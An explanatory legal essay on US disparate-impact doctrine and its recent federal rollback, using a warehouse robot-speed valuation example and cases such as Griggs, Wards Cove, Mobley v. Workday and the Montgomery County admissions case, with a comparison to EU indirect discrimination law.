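Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the job, and both excluded more Black workers than White ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", as well as intentional discrimination. Duke Power therefore lost, even though lower courts had found that it didn't intend to discriminate.

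Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo hostile to the doctrine, sets out the steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes an unequal effect by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
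3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a less unequal effect.

An unequal outcome isn't enough to satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-White people and the other jobs mostly to White people. The Supreme Court said they had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The Court extended disparate-impact claims to housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), but repeated that a gap alone isn't enough. It feared that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

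### A pooled figure in the warehouse

Return to the warehouse whose robots slowed down only near men. Suppose the employer replaces its separate figures for men and women with their average, a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.5 million. Slowing the robots still removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death, so it is now worth $105 per worker. The cost depends on where people work:

| | Packing area | Loading bay |
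|---|---|---|
| Cost of slower robots, per worker | $100 | $130 |
| Worth of the protection, per worker | $105 | $105 |
| Robots | Slow | Fast |
| Black workers | 200 | 600 |
| Other workers | 800 | 400 |

Three-quarters of the Black workers now work beside fast robots, compared with a third of the others. If loaders get no extra pay for the danger, the uncompensated harm averages $79 a year per Black worker and $35 per other worker.

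Most disparate-impact cases are about hiring and promotion, so a court would first have to accept that a robot's speed is an employment practice. The employer would then argue that its figure is the same for everyone and that the gap comes from who works where. After *Wards Cove*, that is a serious defence. The workers' best answer is to redo the calculation with a different figure and keep everything else the same. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the protection is worth $142, so the robots slow down in both areas and the gap disappears.

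The gap would also disappear if the employer *lowered* its figure below $10 million, because the robots would then stay fast everywhere. Disparate-impact law compares groups, so it doesn't help workers whose employer endangers them all equally.

The employer could try to justify the practice by saying it weighs cost against safety the same way throughout the building. Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "business necessity", which Title VII doesn't define.

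The workers could propose the higher official figure as their alternative, but it would cost the employer another $130,000 a year. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case law as requiring an alternative to be equally effective, including in cost. The workers would have a stronger case if marked walkways gave loaders the same protection for $60 each. They couldn't ask for a higher value for Black workers alone, because that would be disparate treatment.

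A pedestrian or a chatbot user usually has no legal claim based on effects alone. If a pooled reward model makes a content filter miss more threats against one ethnic group, the people threatened would struggle to find a federal discrimination law to sue under. A constitutional claim wouldn't help them even against a government, because they would have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

### The federal retreat

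On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The housing department, HUD (2026), quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since the Supreme Court had required proof of a specific cause in *Wards Cove* in 1989.

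Federal agencies then began to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 30 September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. Workers can still sue, but they have to build the case themselves.

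In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. According to a later proposal, HUD (2026), private plaintiffs could already sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so only agencies could enforce the disparate-impact rules. Suppose a police force with Justice Department funding uses dispatch software whose neutral settings leave Black neighbourhoods waiting longer. Before the change, the department could have acted because of the longer waits alone, but now it would need evidence of intent.

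The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims at all. A lender's model weighs the harm of refusing a good borrower against the harm of a default. If it uses the same exchange rate between those harms for everyone and refuses more good borrowers from one ethnic group, the CFPB no longer treats that effect as unlawful. The effect might still be unlawful under state lending laws or, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act.

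In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete its own disparate-impact regulations for housing and leave the subject to the courts, but it had not finalized the proposal as of August. HUD says the deletion wouldn't affect anyone's rights. People could still sue under *Inclusive Communities*, but they would lose a written test that sets out what each side has to prove.

HUD also points out that, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts don't have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. For the same reason, a court could reject the CFPB's new reading of the credit law if someone challenges it.

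### The memo on Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its memo on 9 June 2026, at the EEOC's request. It concludes that liability based on effects alone is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. An employer who fears a lawsuit over any racial gap can stay safe by making sure that no gap appears. The memo would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination.

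It would also make each step harder for workers. They would have to give specific facts about causation from the start of the case and prove that their alternative works equally well. The employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The warehouse would almost certainly pass that test, since comparing costs with benefits is a rational way to set a robot's speed.

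*Griggs* is a problem for this theory because Duke Power lost despite the finding that it hadn't intended to discriminate. The memo argues that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The memo may well be right about the company, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding and still ruled against Duke Power.

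The worry about incentives is more persuasive, and the Supreme Court recently acted on a similar worry. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. *Callais* interpreted a different statute, and Congress explicitly wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII, but the ruling makes the Court more likely to narrow that test.

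For now, the memo is advice to the executive branch. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the memo does not change any statute or bind any court.

### What courts still allow

*Mobley v. Workday*, the lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, has meanwhile continued. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let applicants over 40 sue together, because they alleged that Workday's AI recommendation system was a single policy affecting them all. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants, though she wasn't bound by it. The June memo might likewise influence judges who don't have to follow it.

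In June, Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. Finally, it says applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether they applied to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

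These are one side's claims, but anyone who challenged a pooled valuation could face the same lack of data. If a company doesn't record its users' race or age, a challenger has little evidence to prove an unequal effect. An auditor's matched pairs wouldn't provide that evidence, because they don't show how a neutral figure affects groups whose circumstances differ.

A valuation built into software does help plaintiffs in one way. It is hard to challenge the separate judgments of hundreds of managers as one practice, but a single figure in the code is plainly one policy, unless each customer can change it. Workday argues that its own software is not one policy because each customer switches it on and configures it.

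### What the states are doing

DCI Consulting reports that four states have recently put disparate impact into their own laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states declared the doctrine valid and enforceable in joint guidance, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) reports that 15 states and the District of Columbia have sued HUD, accusing it of threatening the funding of state agencies that enforce housing protections broader than the federal ones.

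Laws written specifically for AI have been less protective. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It also drops annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure of AI use and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Someone harmed by a pooled valuation in Colorado will therefore have to rely mostly on ordinary discrimination law. A provision described in Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) should help them, because it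 stops developers and deployers from using a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other.

Texas sided with the federal government. According to National Law Review, the state's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone isn't enough to prove that intent. A Texas employer can still face a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, because a state law can't override a federal one.

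### Neutral weights with a racial purpose

Income-based equity weights don't mention race, but they will tend to shift spending towards Black and Hispanic Americans, whose incomes are lower on average. That effect alone is unlikely to cause legal trouble. The risk is greater if a designer chose the weights in order to help a particular racial group.

The Office of Legal Counsel considers any race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Similarly, the CFPB's new rule for lenders still bans neutral criteria that serve as proxies for race or sex when the lender means to either help or hurt a group.

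Suppose an employer learns of an equally effective practice with a smaller racial gap. Under the memo, refusing to adopt it may be evidence of discrimination, but the memo's reasoning suggests that adopting it because of the racial gap is discrimination too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case about the discarded promotion exam, the Supreme Court allowed employers to make such a change only if they have strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It didn't decide whether the Constitution allows the change even then.

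Better-paid groups could also have a claim, because the Court said in *Griggs* that Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike. If an employer's income weights left White workers with less protection, they could bring a disparate-impact claim, which would have to pass the same three steps.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The school district had begun considering poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students admitted fell. Parents sued in 2020, and the district later switched to a lottery. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that children from richer schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter the lottery. The parents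 say the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at Asian American students' expense, while the district calls it a "colorblind lottery".

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (Somin, 2026) explains that a neutral policy is lawful under this rule even if officials adopted it specifically to admit fewer students from one group, as long as that group's share of places at least matches its share of applicants. Somin strongly opposes the rule and is married to a lawyer who fought it in an earlier Virginia case. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2024, though three justices wanted to.

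The same question could arise with equity weights. Suppose a city uses income weights to decide where to build safer road crossings, and its officials write in emails that they want to move money to Black neighbourhoods. Asian American residents, who make up 20% of the population, would receive 30% of the benefits without the weights and 24% with them.

| How a court measures harm | Comparison | Are Asian American residents worse off? |
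|---|---|---|
| Against the group's share of the population | 24% and 20% | No |
| Against what the group would have received without weights | 24% and 30% | Yes |

If the school district wins, the residents' claim would probably fail at the outset, whatever the emails contain. But a road-safety budget has several possible comparison pools, unlike a school with a clear pool of applicants. For example, if Asian Americans make up 28% of the pedestrians hit by cars, a 24% share of the benefits is less than proportionate.

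**If the parents win**, the residents could go ahead with their claim without showing that they received less than their share. This wouldn't make income weights unlawful. The residents would still have to prove a racial purpose, and the city could try to show that it would have adopted the same weights anyway. The Court could also pick a different measure of harm or send the case back without choosing one.

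The parents make a strong argument that, under the lower courts' rule, a government can set racial targets, meet them and never have to explain its motives. But if motive alone were enough to start a lawsuit, opponents could take many anti-poverty policies to court by finding a supporter who had mentioned race.

Whichever side wins, the reasons that designers record will matter. A city that bases its weights on evidence of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises has a reason unrelated to race. The city would weaken that defence if it raised the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures this decline, from 1.4 to 2 to close a racial gap.

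A court could apply similar reasoning to an employer under Title VII, or to a carmaker under the 1866 law on contracts.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's race directive, adopted in 2000, covers neutral rules that would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. A claimant does not have to prove intent. The directive applies to goods, services, housing and health care as well as jobs, so it covers decisions that US disparate-impact law does not.

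In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters hung out of reach in a mostly Roma district, the Court of Justice said the practice could be indirect discrimination even if the company had not acted for ethnic reasons. To justify it, the company would have to show that it could not achieve its aims by a less harmful method and that the harm to residents was not out of proportion to those aims. The American three steps do not include the last requirement, so a practice with no good alternative is easier to defend in the United States than in Europe.

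Cost is also a weaker justification in Europe. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about women who shared jobs in the Irish civil service, the Court of Justice held that an employer can't justify indirect sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. A European warehouse operator therefore couldn't defend its fast robots by citing only the extra $130,000. It could argue that it had weighed the money against the workers' safety, so its defense didn't rest on cost alone. But it would then have to defend the $10.5 million figure, and a court might well ask why it hadn't used a higher one.

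Equity weights with an ethnic purpose would be safer in Europe. The race directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a government could be more open about choosing income weights partly to help Roma residents. Companies would have to check how far their national law allows them to do the same.

### The three options compared

The table splits group-specific valuation in two, because separate values by race or sex raise different legal problems from separate values by income.

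| Valuation | Disparate treatment (direct discrimination) | Disparate impact (indirect discrimination) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Low risk, since everyone gets the same figure | Some risk in US employment and housing and under some state laws; higher in the EU |
| Group-specific, by race or sex | Very high risk for employers and governments | Rarely the main issue, because the explicit difference is easier to challenge |
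| Group-specific, by income | Low risk, unless the designer uses income as a stand-in for race or sex | High risk where these laws apply, because groups with lower average incomes get less protection |
| Equity-weighted, by income | Low risk if the purpose is to correct for income; in the US, much higher if the purpose is to help a racial group | Some risk where these laws apply, if groups with higher average incomes lose protection |
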